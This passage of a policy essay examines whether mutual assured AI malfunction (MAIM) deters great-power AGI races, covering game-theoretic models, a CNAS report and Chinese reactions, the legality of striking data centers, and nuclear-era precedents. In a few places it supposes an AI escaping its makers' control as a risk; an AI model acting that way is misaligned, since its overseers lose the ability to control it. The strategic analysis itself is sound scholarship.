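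If the adversary is sure that the United States will get the advantage, US promises not to attack become much harder to believe. A state that intends to attack can make the same promise as one that doesn't, wait until it is dominant, and then break it. The gains could be so large that damage to its reputation would hardly matter. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take over or because power alters the ambitions of those in office. Patell and Guest suggest a more speculative remedy, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control. It could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

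If the United States can't convince China that it would behave well after winning, China has a lasting reason to prevent an American victory, which is an argument in favor of MAIM. Keeping AI projects in private hands may not help much. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. China might therefore see a threat from Washington in a project that a company started for its own reasons. All this suggests that China has a motive for sabotage, but it would have to weigh that motive against the harm that retaliation would do.

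### Games with sabotage and without it

Game theorists have tried to work out what two rational powers would do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race without sabotage, in which two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The country that builds AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either country speeds up, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other speeds up has a chance *x* of winning, which is less than one half.

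Speeding up is each country's best choice, whatever the other does, if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. The left side is then 16. If *c* is 10, both countries speed up, though both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is 20, keeping to the normal pace is also stable if each country expects the other to do the same. A shared fear of the technology can thus produce restraint without any threat. In this model, a believable threat of sabotage would act as an extra loss for only the country that speeds up, so it could produce the same restraint even when *c* is too small to do so alone.

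Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, added sabotage to the two countries' options. In the simplest version, where the United States and China each decide once, they would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but both sabotage each other because sabotage is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Root then allowed for powerful new weapons, repeated decisions and preemptive strikes, and each made the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when he included the accumulating dangers of AI itself, such as misuse and loss of control.

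This result implies that two rational powers would be willing to sabotage each other, as MAIM requires, but not that the threat of sabotage would deter either of them. If sabotage is the best choice whatever the other side does, a country can't avoid being attacked by holding back. Deterrence requires a conditional threat, in which the rival attacks if a state races and leaves it alone if it doesn't. Such a threat is impossible in a game where both sides choose once, at the same time, because neither can respond to what the other has done. Root's basic result is closer to the "unstructured preemption" that Hendrycks and Khoja want to avoid.

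Countries that face the same decision repeatedly can normally make conditional threats. Abraham and her colleagues show that two patient countries can both keep to a normal pace if each knows that the other would speed up permanently after a single breach. This works best when human-level AI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady progress brings large benefits in the meantime. If human-level AI is close, the threat becomes ineffective, because the game ends once one country builds it and the loser has no later turn to retaliate. A threat of sabotage has the same problem, because the sabotage must also happen before then.

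### What the 25 percent means

Delaney's estimate, introduced earlier, is the clearest attempt to put a number on all this:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

The 0.7 is the chance that China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. The first 0.6 is the chance that China attacks and causes a delay of at least six months, so it covers both willingness and technical success. Delaney thinks the strategic case for attacking is strong, but that a government might find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin. The second 0.6 is the chance that the United States then backs down.

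Delaney can multiply the probabilities of the three premises even if the premises are not "largely independent", as the paper describes them. The second probability already assumes that the first premise is true, and the third assumes that the first two are, so multiplying them is correct however closely the premises are connected. It would be a mistake only if Delaney had estimated each probability without considering the other premises. The premises are connected, as Delaney acknowledges, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

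The result is also sensitive to small changes in the three numbers. If each were ten points lower, the product would be 15 percent, and if each were ten points higher, it would be 39 percent. Delaney's figures imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks successfully and the United States refuses to back down. By those figures, a successful Chinese attack would leave the two countries in a dangerous confrontation two times out of five.

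The estimate is a forecast, so it doesn't measure whether anyone is holding back today. Taken literally, it also leaves out the case in which deterrence works perfectly. If the United States expected a successful attack and never began to race, China would have no need to attack, and the second premise would be false. Delaney notes that the best American strategy might then be not to race, at least not visibly, but the multiplication doesn't include a separate probability for that case. Calculating the chance that deterrence works would require estimates of how likely American leaders are to expect an attack and how likely they are to change their plans because of it.

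## Could a government adopt and use such a threat?

American and Chinese leaders would each be more likely to expect an attack on a dangerous AI project of their own if the other side had warned them of one. Neither government has publicly done so. To make the threat a standing policy, a government would have to announce in peacetime that it would sabotage or bomb a rival's AI project under certain conditions, and its successors would have to keep to that policy. Preparing in secret is easier but deters less.

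### Secret readiness and declared threats

Take a rival that has privately resolved to attack if a recursion begins, and would follow through nine times in ten. The racing state doesn't know this. It puts the chance that such a resolution exists at 30 percent, and thinks that without one the rival would attack only one time in ten. Its estimate of the chance of an attack is then

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

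If the rival announces its policy, and the racing state becomes 80 percent sure that the policy is real, the estimate rises to

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

In one case from the earlier table, where an attack works 90 percent of the time and adds a cost of 40, the threat deters once this estimate reaches 71 percent. The rival's plans deter only after the announcement, even though the announcement doesn't change them.

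The invented 80 percent is too high, because a government that was bluffing could make the same announcement. Rivals have more reason to believe it if backing down would embarrass the government in front of its voters, party or allies, since a bluffing government is more likely to have to back down. The political risks that make leaders reluctant to declare such a threat would therefore help make it believable.

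Secret preparations can have some effect if the other side discovers them. Legal Daily's *外交部：强烈不满美方再次借网络安全问题向中方泼脏水* (2026) reports that on August 27, 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the United States of hacking China's critical infrastructure and setting up access for large-scale sabotage later. He cited an alleged National Security Agency operation against the center that keeps China's official time, and complained that Washington had never responded. Lin was answering American accusations that Chinese hackers had broken into government agencies.

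If Chinese officials believe this, they already think the United States could do serious damage, and they may be more careful in general. But the accusation has nothing to do with AI. Chinese officials can't tell from planted code which kind of AI research would lead Washington to use it, and Washington hasn't said. China can also remove any code it finds, which weakens the threat.

### What "Superpowers and AGI" recommends

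The closest thing to a public test of the idea began the same day, when CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a national security staffer in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific program. He assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) is imminent or already exists. He then considers what Washington and Beijing might do in four phases: while both pursue it, when one is about to get it, when only one has it, and when both do.

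Stokes makes nine recommendations to American policymakers, none of which calls for a strike on China or for announcing that the United States would carry one out. The two mentioned earlier are an exercise on stopping China from developing AGI and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first. He also wants a technically sophisticated way to track progress towards AGI, and diplomatic channels on AI with both allies and China. The rest concern such things as investment, keeping American technology from helping Chinese developers, and cushioning AI's effects on society.

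Guancha's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), drawing on the South China Morning Post, reports that Stokes lists diplomatic, espionage and cyber options, as well as "kinetic" ones such as attacks on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before China has finished developing it. He ranks strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French site Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. He is less worried about sabotage by infiltrators or hackers. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

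This is much the same order as MAIM's escalation ladder, and it has the same weakness, that the safest options deter least.

The headlines varied in accuracy. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) is fair, since Stokes does want the government to consider them. The OECD database entry and Guancha's headline both misdescribed this as a proposal to attack. CNAS promoted the report in its September 2 newsletter, *Sharper* (2026), without mentioning strikes. The newsletter also listed an article in which Stokes and a colleague urged President Trump to talk to Xi Jinping about military AI. Stokes seems to want Washington to plan for the worst case while negotiating to avoid it.

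At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Agencies that already had a policy of attacking dangerous AI projects would have done this work. But Stokes left government years ago and may not know what they have done in secret, so his advice is only modest evidence that they haven't done it.

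His analysis also gives leaders reasons not to adopt the threat. He writes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might sometimes fail. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. A president who accepted both judgments would struggle to justify risking war over a Chinese training run.

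The exercise that Stokes recommends is also one-sided, because it concerns only stopping China. If Washington declared that any bid for dominance justified an attack, it would give Beijing a justification for attacking American projects. American leaders could avoid this by threatening only China, but that would only protect their own lead.

### How Americans and Chinese reacted

Stokes's suggestion committed nobody to anything, but it met opposition at home within days. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, called it reckless to attack Chinese data centers over what they might be used for. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026) reports that Hartung warned of a war between two nuclear powers and that Stokes accepts that strikes could lead to full-scale war. CNAS had also published more cautious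 advice. In a December 2025 commentary, it described proposals on AGI ranging from military preemption to a "Manhattan Project" to build it, and argued for humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

Chinese media gave the report a good deal of attention. Guancha, a nationalist news site, wrote that competition in technology is no reason to declare war, but added that a think tank's report is not an American government decision. The Shanghai broadcaster Kankan News, in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), presented talk of attacking Chinese data centers as a sign of American anxiety and included comments from Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute.

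The most detailed answer came from Hu Xijin, the retired editor of the Global Times, a nationalist state-owned newspaper. In *若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026) ("If the US military strikes Chinese data centers, we should hit targets in its homeland"), he argues that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war. He says it should retaliate against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and against the United States itself, for instance with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. He wants China to pass 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, ahead of the Pentagon's forecast of 2030. He insists that he doesn't want a war and that the aim is to make American hawks afraid even to think of bombing a data center.

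Hu's threat is also meant to deter, but it would protect China's AI projects from attack and would not discourage China from a bid for dominance. If Washington adopted the threat that Stokes discusses and Beijing adopted Hu's, Beijing's threat would partly offset Washington's.

His article also suggests some drawbacks of a declaration. The American bases and data centers on his list are mostly in other countries, so allies such as Japan would be in danger because of a policy they hadn't chosen. They might demand a say in it, or refuse to let the United States use their territory. The rival would have a public reason to build more warheads, move its AI projects into safer places and hide its progress, which would all make the threat harder to carry out. These are one commentator's proposals, and Beijing might do less, but Chinese planners would probably adopt some of them if an American president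 made the threat.

No American or Chinese official appears to have publicly endorsed or responded to the idea of strikes. Hu, who stresses that he writes as a private citizen, observes that officials on neither side discuss such extreme scenarios in public. 蕃新聞 reports that the two governments were preparing for AI safety talks at the time. Either government could have secret plans, but as of autumn 2026 the threat had been discussed by think tanks and columnists and not declared by any government.

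### The law on attacking a data center

Officials also have legal reasons for keeping quiet. Training an AI model is lawful and commercially ordinary. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, puts Amazon's investment at $100 billion, up $20 billion from 2024, Google's at $85 billion and Meta's at $72 billion, and attributes this spending to AI's economic promise. No treaty prohibits these companies from training a more capable model.

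Private ownership also makes it unclear whom to threaten. Beijing can warn the White House, but companies decide what to train, and an American president might need new legal powers to stop them. A government can't give in to a threat if it doesn't control the activity that provoked it. It could take control in an emergency, though perhaps not before the training run was over.

Under the law of war, a data center is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A company that runs military software may therefore lose some of its protection. Iran used a similar argument when it claimed responsibility for hitting Amazon's sites. The attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians, which could be considerable if hospitals and banks depend on the same building.

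The rules on starting a war are a greater obstacle. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state needn't wait to be attacked before defending itself, and they usually apply a test from the *Caroline* case. In 1837, British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later argued that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

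An intelligence recursion that takes months to produce superintelligence doesn't meet that test, because a government would have time to deliberate and to try negotiation or economic pressure first. It would also be hard for a state to argue that it had no choice if it attacked on an alarm with a one in four chance of being right. The Security Council may authorize force against a lesser danger, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution against their own projects.

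Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as attacks. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that if a use of force would be unlawful, declaring readiness to use it is an unlawful threat. A government that announces a plan to bomb a data center may therefore violate the Charter even if it never attacks. Preparing the same attack in secret may break no rule until the government acts, but secret preparations deter less.

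The law is less strict about actions lower on the escalation ladder. International law has no general ban on spying. A cyberattack that quietly spoils a training run without damaging equipment probably doesn't count as a use of force, though many governments would regard it as a violation of their sovereignty. A state may sometimes break a rule in response to a rival's breach, but that justification doesn't apply here because training the model was lawful. Governments can carry out such operations and deny them, but would find it awkward to publish a policy of doing so.

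Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, and that sabotage could then be a proportionate response. They expect norms to shift until states can justify such sabotage at home and abroad. They would also tie the threat to concrete national security interests so that it doesn't look like an attack on technology in general.

The claim about acts of war is weak as a statement of present law. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression requires the use of armed force, and a company that trains a model uses none. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice ruled that international law limits a state's armaments only where the state has accepted the limit. If a state may build missiles, it is hard to see why building an AI that might someday design them would be an attack.

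Defenders of MAIM have better arguments about anticipatory self-defense. The American and British governments, in dealing with terrorists, have read "imminent" to include cases in which a state may not get another chance to act. That reading might cover a rival whose AI was about to make all resistance impossible. The 1996 opinion also left open whether even nuclear weapons might be lawful when a state's survival is at stake. But both arguments still require an expected attack, so a government would have to show that the rival meant to use its AI against others. The rival could point to millions of ordinary customers as evidence of peaceful use. Neither argument covers loss of control, since an accident has no attacker. A government that feared an accident would have to plead necessity, an excuse that requires a grave and imminent danger and can't justify a war of aggression.

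Norms do shift, as Hendrycks and Khoja say. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but few governments protested when Israel destroyed a Syrian one in 2007. If an AI caused a disaster, or states signed a treaty banning a recursion, an attack on a forbidden project could seem legitimate surprisingly soon. A treaty would help the attacker most, because it could then accuse the victim of breaking a rule, and no such rule exists now.

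Great powers have broken the UN Charter before, and a government that feared for its survival would probably do the same. The law matters more in peacetime, because ministers have to defend a declared threat to parliaments, allies and their own lawyers for years before any emergency. If leaders could justify the threat only after the danger had become obvious, it would be poorly suited to preventing that danger.

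### Advice to escape the threat

Some strategists want governments to renounce the threat. Mazarr proposes what he calls a mirror image of MAIM, in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington could make this an official doctrine, back it with transparency, and work with Beijing on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. It would also have to show restraint in using its new AI capabilities, so that others didn't conclude it meant to subjugate them.

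Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. His plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has three other parts: better intelligence on foreign AI programs, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. To make the AI industry resilient, he would hide and disperse parts of it, harden and actively defend its sites, and add spare capacity. For the rest of society, he proposes much stronger cybersecurity and plans to keep essential services running during a disruption.

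A pledge would be hard to enforce, because if training runs often fail by themselves, a victim may be unable to prove that the other side broke it. The bargain is also uneven. The United States would give up an attack it may never need and gain some protection for its world-leading projects, while China would give up one of its few means of stopping an American superintelligence. Beijing might still sign if it shared Mazarr's view that AI will advance gradually. If it feared a recursion, it would want much more in return, perhaps limits on the American projects.

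Frelinger and Mueller reach a similar conclusion without relying on pledges. Their AGI Rideout strategy, published through RAND in April 2026, is meant to let the United States avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and keep its options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it. They would make the AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Those countermeasures could reduce the fear that starts the argument for MAIM, because a country that expected to withstand a rival's AI-designed weapons would have less reason to attack the rival's data centers. It would still have to worry about an AI that nobody controlled.

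This advice conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, while Mazarr regards vulnerability as the danger. He argues that mutual assured destruction rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM bases stability on a constant threat to attack first. Both sides have a point, because resilience protects a peaceful project from a mistaken attack but protects a reckless project just as well. In the earlier table, if better protection cuts an attack's chance of success from 90 to 60 percent, the racing state has to be 91 percent sure of being attacked before it holds back, up from 71 percent.

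Such advice doesn't prove that MAIM is absent. Strategists also tried to escape mutual assured destruction, as Mazarr acknowledges, and Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles in 1983. Mutual assured destruction persisted because nobody could build a good enough shield. In one respect the advice even supports Hendrycks and his co-authors. It suggests that American AI projects are exposed, because there would be little point in urging resilience if they were already safe.

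None of these strategists treats American developers as already holding back for fear of Chinese sabotage, which counts against a working deterrent. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disrupting American progress, which they evidently expect to continue, and Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing. The United States could also act without China's consent to reduce the vulnerability they describe, and American companies have commercial reasons to buy some of the needed protection anyway.

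## Does the nuclear record support the comparison?

Under mutual assured destruction, each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after absorbing an all-out attack, so neither gains by attacking first. If a surprise attack could destroy all of a country's bombers, missiles and submarines, the country would have no second strike, and an enemy would be tempted to attack first. Both superpowers therefore spent heavily on weapons that were hard to find or destroy, above all missile submarines. In the 1960s the American defense secretary Robert McNamara set a rough standard for "assured destruction": after the worst Soviet attack, the United States should still be able to kill about a quarter of the Soviet population and wreck half of Soviet industry.

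Hendrycks and his co-authors compare MAIM with this standoff. A closer Cold War precedent is the set of cases in which one state watched another build a bomb and had to decide whether to stop it.

### Seven features of nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make mutual assured destruction work, and judge MAIM on each.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM, in their judgment |
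|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | Nobody can mistake a nuclear launch | Lacking, because AI advances gradually |
| Visibility | A country can see missiles coming in time to react | Lacking, because developers may hide their work and outsiders may misjudge it |
| Attribution | The victim knows who fired | Lacking, because an AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Surviving forces | The means of retaliation outlast a first strike | Uncertain |
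| Effective response | Retaliation gets through | Uncertain, because a project could rebuild or move |
| Control | Bombs don't launch themselves | Uncertain, because an AI might escape its makers |
| Mutual understanding | Both sides know all of the above | Lacking so far |

Poor attribution matters less here than some of the other problems. The example given is an attack by an "autonomous swarm with no clear operator", which is a worry about AI weapons. MAIM requires identifying the state that runs a dangerous AI project, and a thousand-megawatt data center can be located.

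Control is a more complicated case. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that some danger of events getting out of hand made nuclear threats easier to believe. Arms Control Wonk (2017), a blog on nuclear policy, explains that he valued American nuclear weapons in Europe less for winning a land war than for the risk that a Soviet invasion would lead to a local nuclear exchange and then a general one, whatever anybody intended. An AI that escapes its makers' control is a different danger because it threatens them even if nobody attacks. But that danger also gives rivals another reason to stop the project, so it counts for MAIM at least as much as against it.

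Hendrycks and Khoja find such comparisons unhelpful. They point out that nuclear deterrence has succeeded even though its own assumptions (rational leaders, a secure second strike and overwhelming arsenals) have come under strain. That is true, but the condition worked out earlier suggests why it could succeed anyway. Suppose again that winning is worth 100 and restraint 20, and that retaliation inflicts a loss of 10,000 on the attacker without taking away what it has won. The threat then deters once the attacker puts the chance of retaliation above 0.8 percent. In the comparable case for MAIM, with an added loss of 40 and a retaliatory attack that works 90 percent of the time, the figure was 80 / (40 + 0.9 × 80), or 71 percent. Nuclear deterrence can therefore work despite much more doubt about warning systems and a president's nerve than a threat aimed mainly at an AI project could withstand.

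Mazarr objects that MAIM relies on attacking first rather than on retaliation. He accepts that both superpowers toyed with weapons and doctrines for a first strike, but he thinks their leaders always recognized that a large nuclear attack would be futile. The difference between threatening to attack first and threatening to retaliate matters most in a crisis. A president with submarines at sea can wait to find out whether a warning is false, because the submarines can still retaliate an hour later, while a government that relies on MAIM may lose its chance to act by waiting.

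Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two structures differ. They write that MAIM is a form of preemption, that the original paper drew the parallel for "pedagogical" purposes, and that their argument rests on features peculiar to AI. But that paper's abstract describes MAIM as resembling mutual assured destruction, and the resemblance is much of what makes it plausible that a stable standoff already exists. If the parallel is only a teaching device, the long nuclear peace is not evidence for MAIM. They prefer the example of American action against Iran's nuclear program, where threats did not make attacks unnecessary.

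### Did nuclear deterrence arise by default?

Nobody designed mutual assured destruction in 1945. McGeorge Bundy, in his history of the bomb, judged that the Americans who made that year's decisions were thinking of "the immediate not the distant prospect", as quoted in a New York Review of Books review. Bundy also found that President Truman evaded serious talks with the Soviet Union about the weapon's future.

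In the early 1980s Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued for what he called existential deterrence, the view that nuclear weapons deter because they exist. In his view, leaders don't need to believe any particular threat or study the other side's doctrine to be deterred. They can't know how a war would unfold, but they know it could destroy their cities, and that is enough to make them avoid one. He had written in 1969 that real political leaders would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder.

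Bundy's account of nuclear deterrence is the best precedent for the claim that MAIM already exists. The United States and China each know that the other has capable hackers and long-range missiles. A leader who considered starting an intelligence recursion couldn't be sure how the other side would respond, and that doubt alone might discourage the attempt. If Bundy was right, it matters less that neither government has announced a policy of sabotage.

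But Bundy was writing about arsenals that either side could still use after the strongest possible attack, and about a danger that everybody understood because they had seen Hiroshima and the hydrogen bomb tests. There is no known case of a government crippling a rival's leading AI project, and most steps on MAIM's escalation ladder would destroy a model or a building, or set the victim back some months. A leader might accept those losses if the expected gain were large. Existential deterrence would apply to AI mainly through the fear that sabotage might end in nuclear war, and that fear restrains the saboteur as well.

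Albert Wohlstetter of RAND argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that even nuclear weapons do not deter by default. He was disputing a belief he found in Winston Churchill, George Kennan and most Western writers on the subject, that two nuclear arsenals simply cancel each other out. "Deterrence, however, is not automatic", he wrote, because a country deters an attack only if it can still strike back afterward. A retaliatory force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime. In war it must survive the attack, receive its orders, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses, and destroy targets that the enemy may have dispersed or sheltered. If a bomber had an independent 80 percent chance of succeeding at each of these five wartime steps, it would complete its mission about one time in three.

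Wohlstetter cited a journalist who thought ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with ten thousand warheads. Wohlstetter put the chance of one surviving at around one in a million, even if the bombers were dispersed and in strong shelters. He also noted that many people believed a third of America's strategic bombers were in the air and ready for combat at all times. According to congressional hearings, the strategic bombers averaged 31 hours of flying a month, about 4 percent of the time.

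Wohlstetter would presumably have asked the same kind of question about MAIM. China's hackers can deter the United States only if they can get into American data centers, stay hidden, receive an order in time, and do damage that the developer can't repair.

The nuclear record gives some support to each view. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but its ability to retaliate after an American first strike remained doubtful until well into the 1960s. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300, by McNamara's later count, yet Kennedy was still very anxious to avoid a war. So a deterrent of some kind existed before either side had met Wohlstetter's conditions or agreed on a doctrine. But the Soviet Union had needed years of deliberate and very expensive work to get those 300 warheads.

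Governments also had to maintain the nuclear balance. An antimissile system that could shoot down the missiles an enemy had left after a first strike might tempt its owner to strike first. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited themselves to two defensive sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the treaty to show that mutual deterrence "demanded deliberate maintenance", and suggest similar understandings not to fortify data centers.

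The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty counts against the claim that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is already in place. The superpowers both recognized that they were vulnerable, yet they still negotiated over that vulnerability for two and a half years. The United States and China have no comparable agreement to leave their AI projects open to attack, and American strategists are urging that such projects be defended. But nuclear deterrence long predated the treaty, and neither side became able to disarm the other after the United States withdrew in 2002. Deterrence can exist without a treaty when the weapons are destructive enough and defenses against them are poor. Data centers, however, can have useful defenses, unlike cities under nuclear attack.

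### Attacks on unfinished bombs

A government considering sabotaging a rival's AI project faces much the same choice as one watching a rival develop nuclear weapons. The cases below include the main ones in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey by Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University. They also include the later attacks on Iran.

| Program | Threat or attack | Could the target hit back? | Did the program stop? |
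|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Neither, though some Americans urged war | Yes, in Western Europe | No |
| China, 1961–64 | No attack; the United States considered one in secret | Yes, against American forces and allies in Asia | No |
| China, 1969 | Soviet hints of an attack | Yes, with a huge army and a few nuclear weapons | No |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israeli air strike | Barely; it was at war with Iran | It lost its reactor and began a secret program |
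| Syria, 2007 | Israeli air strike | Yes, but it chose not to | Apparently |
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States prepared to attack | Yes, against South Korea | Plutonium production stopped for eight years |
| Iran, to 2026 | Sabotage, killings, then air strikes | Yes, with missiles and drones | Air strikes set it back, without settling the matter |

The Soviet case should have been the easiest for a government inclined to prevention, because only the United States had the bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually close to pacifism, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. Scholars still argue over whether he wanted an attack or only an ultimatum. The Truman administration rejected preventive war, and in 1950 Truman publicly called it a weapon of dictators. He also had practical reasons to reject it, since the American stockpile was small at first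 and the Red Army could have overrun Western Europe. American intelligence was also badly wrong about timing. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

Kennedy was more tempted by an attack on China. According to Fuhrmann, the options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants. In 1963 Kennedy's envoy to Moscow tried without success to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would join in or tolerate American action. In September 1964 Bundy and Johnson's other senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. They feared the military consequences, and some State Department analysts had concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power less than people expected. China tested its bomb the next month. Because Washington never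 made a clear threat, there was little to deter Beijing.

The crisis of 1969 is closer to MAIM because both the Soviet Union and China had nuclear weapons. After deadly clashes on their border in March, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's nuclear sites, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to such an attack. China had exploded a hydrogen bomb but had few means of delivering one. Its leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing and put their forces on alert, and they agreed to talks about the border. The Soviet threat therefore helped bring about negotiations, whether or not the Soviet Union ever meant to attack, but China conceded little by negotiating and continued its nuclear program.

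Before Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in June 1981, the Iraqi nuclear program had faced attacks resembling most of the steps on MAIM's escalation ladder. In 1979 saboteurs in France blew up reactor parts awaiting shipment to Iraq, and in 1980 an Egyptian physicist who worked for the program was murdered in Paris. Many people blamed Israel for both. Iranian jets then slightly damaged the reactor in September 1980. Iraq kept building throughout. After the Israeli strike it turned to enriching uranium in secret, and foreign governments missed much of that work until after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the strike slowed Iraq down or made it try harder.

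Every government that wanted a bomb knew that Israel had bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor. Syria built a reactor anyway and hid it. Israel's prime minister asked George W. Bush to bomb the site in 2007, but Bush thought that an attack without warning or public justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed it instead and kept quiet, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria then bulldozed the ruins. The strike destroyed the reactor, but the example of Osiraq had led Syria to hide its project rather than abandon it.

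North Korea is a better case for defenders of MAIM. William Perry, the American defense secretary in 1994, later wrote that his government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea's nuclear program. The two countries made a deal instead, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for promised reactors and fuel. The threat and the offer together delayed the program by eight years, though North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM could achieve about the same kind of delay.

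Iran lived under threat of attack for longer than any of the others, and it also suffered sabotage and assassinations. Georgia Tech describes a data set in which at least four countries targeted scientists in nine national nuclear programs, with Iranians among the most frequent victims since 1950. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing weapons in 2003 but continued to enrich uranium. Fear of attack may have been one reason it stopped designing them. If so, Iran was partly deterred, since it went two decades without building a weapon but used that time to get very close to being able to build one.

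Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites nine days later. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. The Pentagon estimated that the bombing had set the nuclear program back one to two years, but international inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. That war had other aims too, but it is hard to believe that either government thought the first campaign had solved the problem. Other states may also have noticed that Iran was attacked even though it had stopped short of building a bomb.

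### What the statistics show

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to do so when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when the target had a highly autocratic government, and when the two countries' foreign policies diverged.

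Their estimate for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The figure is in their statistical model's units, not a percentage, but an effect nearly three standard errors from zero is unlikely to be chance. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that another team reran the data and code in 2020 and got the same number. The rerun confirms the arithmetic but can't confirm the authors' judgments about what a government "seriously considered", which matter with so few cases.

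MAIM gets its strongest support from the finding that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter states from attacking nuclear programs. Fear of international condemnation did not seem to matter either. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that a sufficiently frightened state will accept serious consequences. This supports the second meaning of "already exists", that states are willing to act.

Fuhrmann's survey of the cases gives a different impression. In it, the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military cost, and India held back from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. The difference may come from counting plans alongside attacks. Fear of a rival's bomb could lead a government to consider a strike, and fear of the consequences could then stop it from going ahead. MAIM requires the rival to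 reliably carry out the strike despite that second fear.

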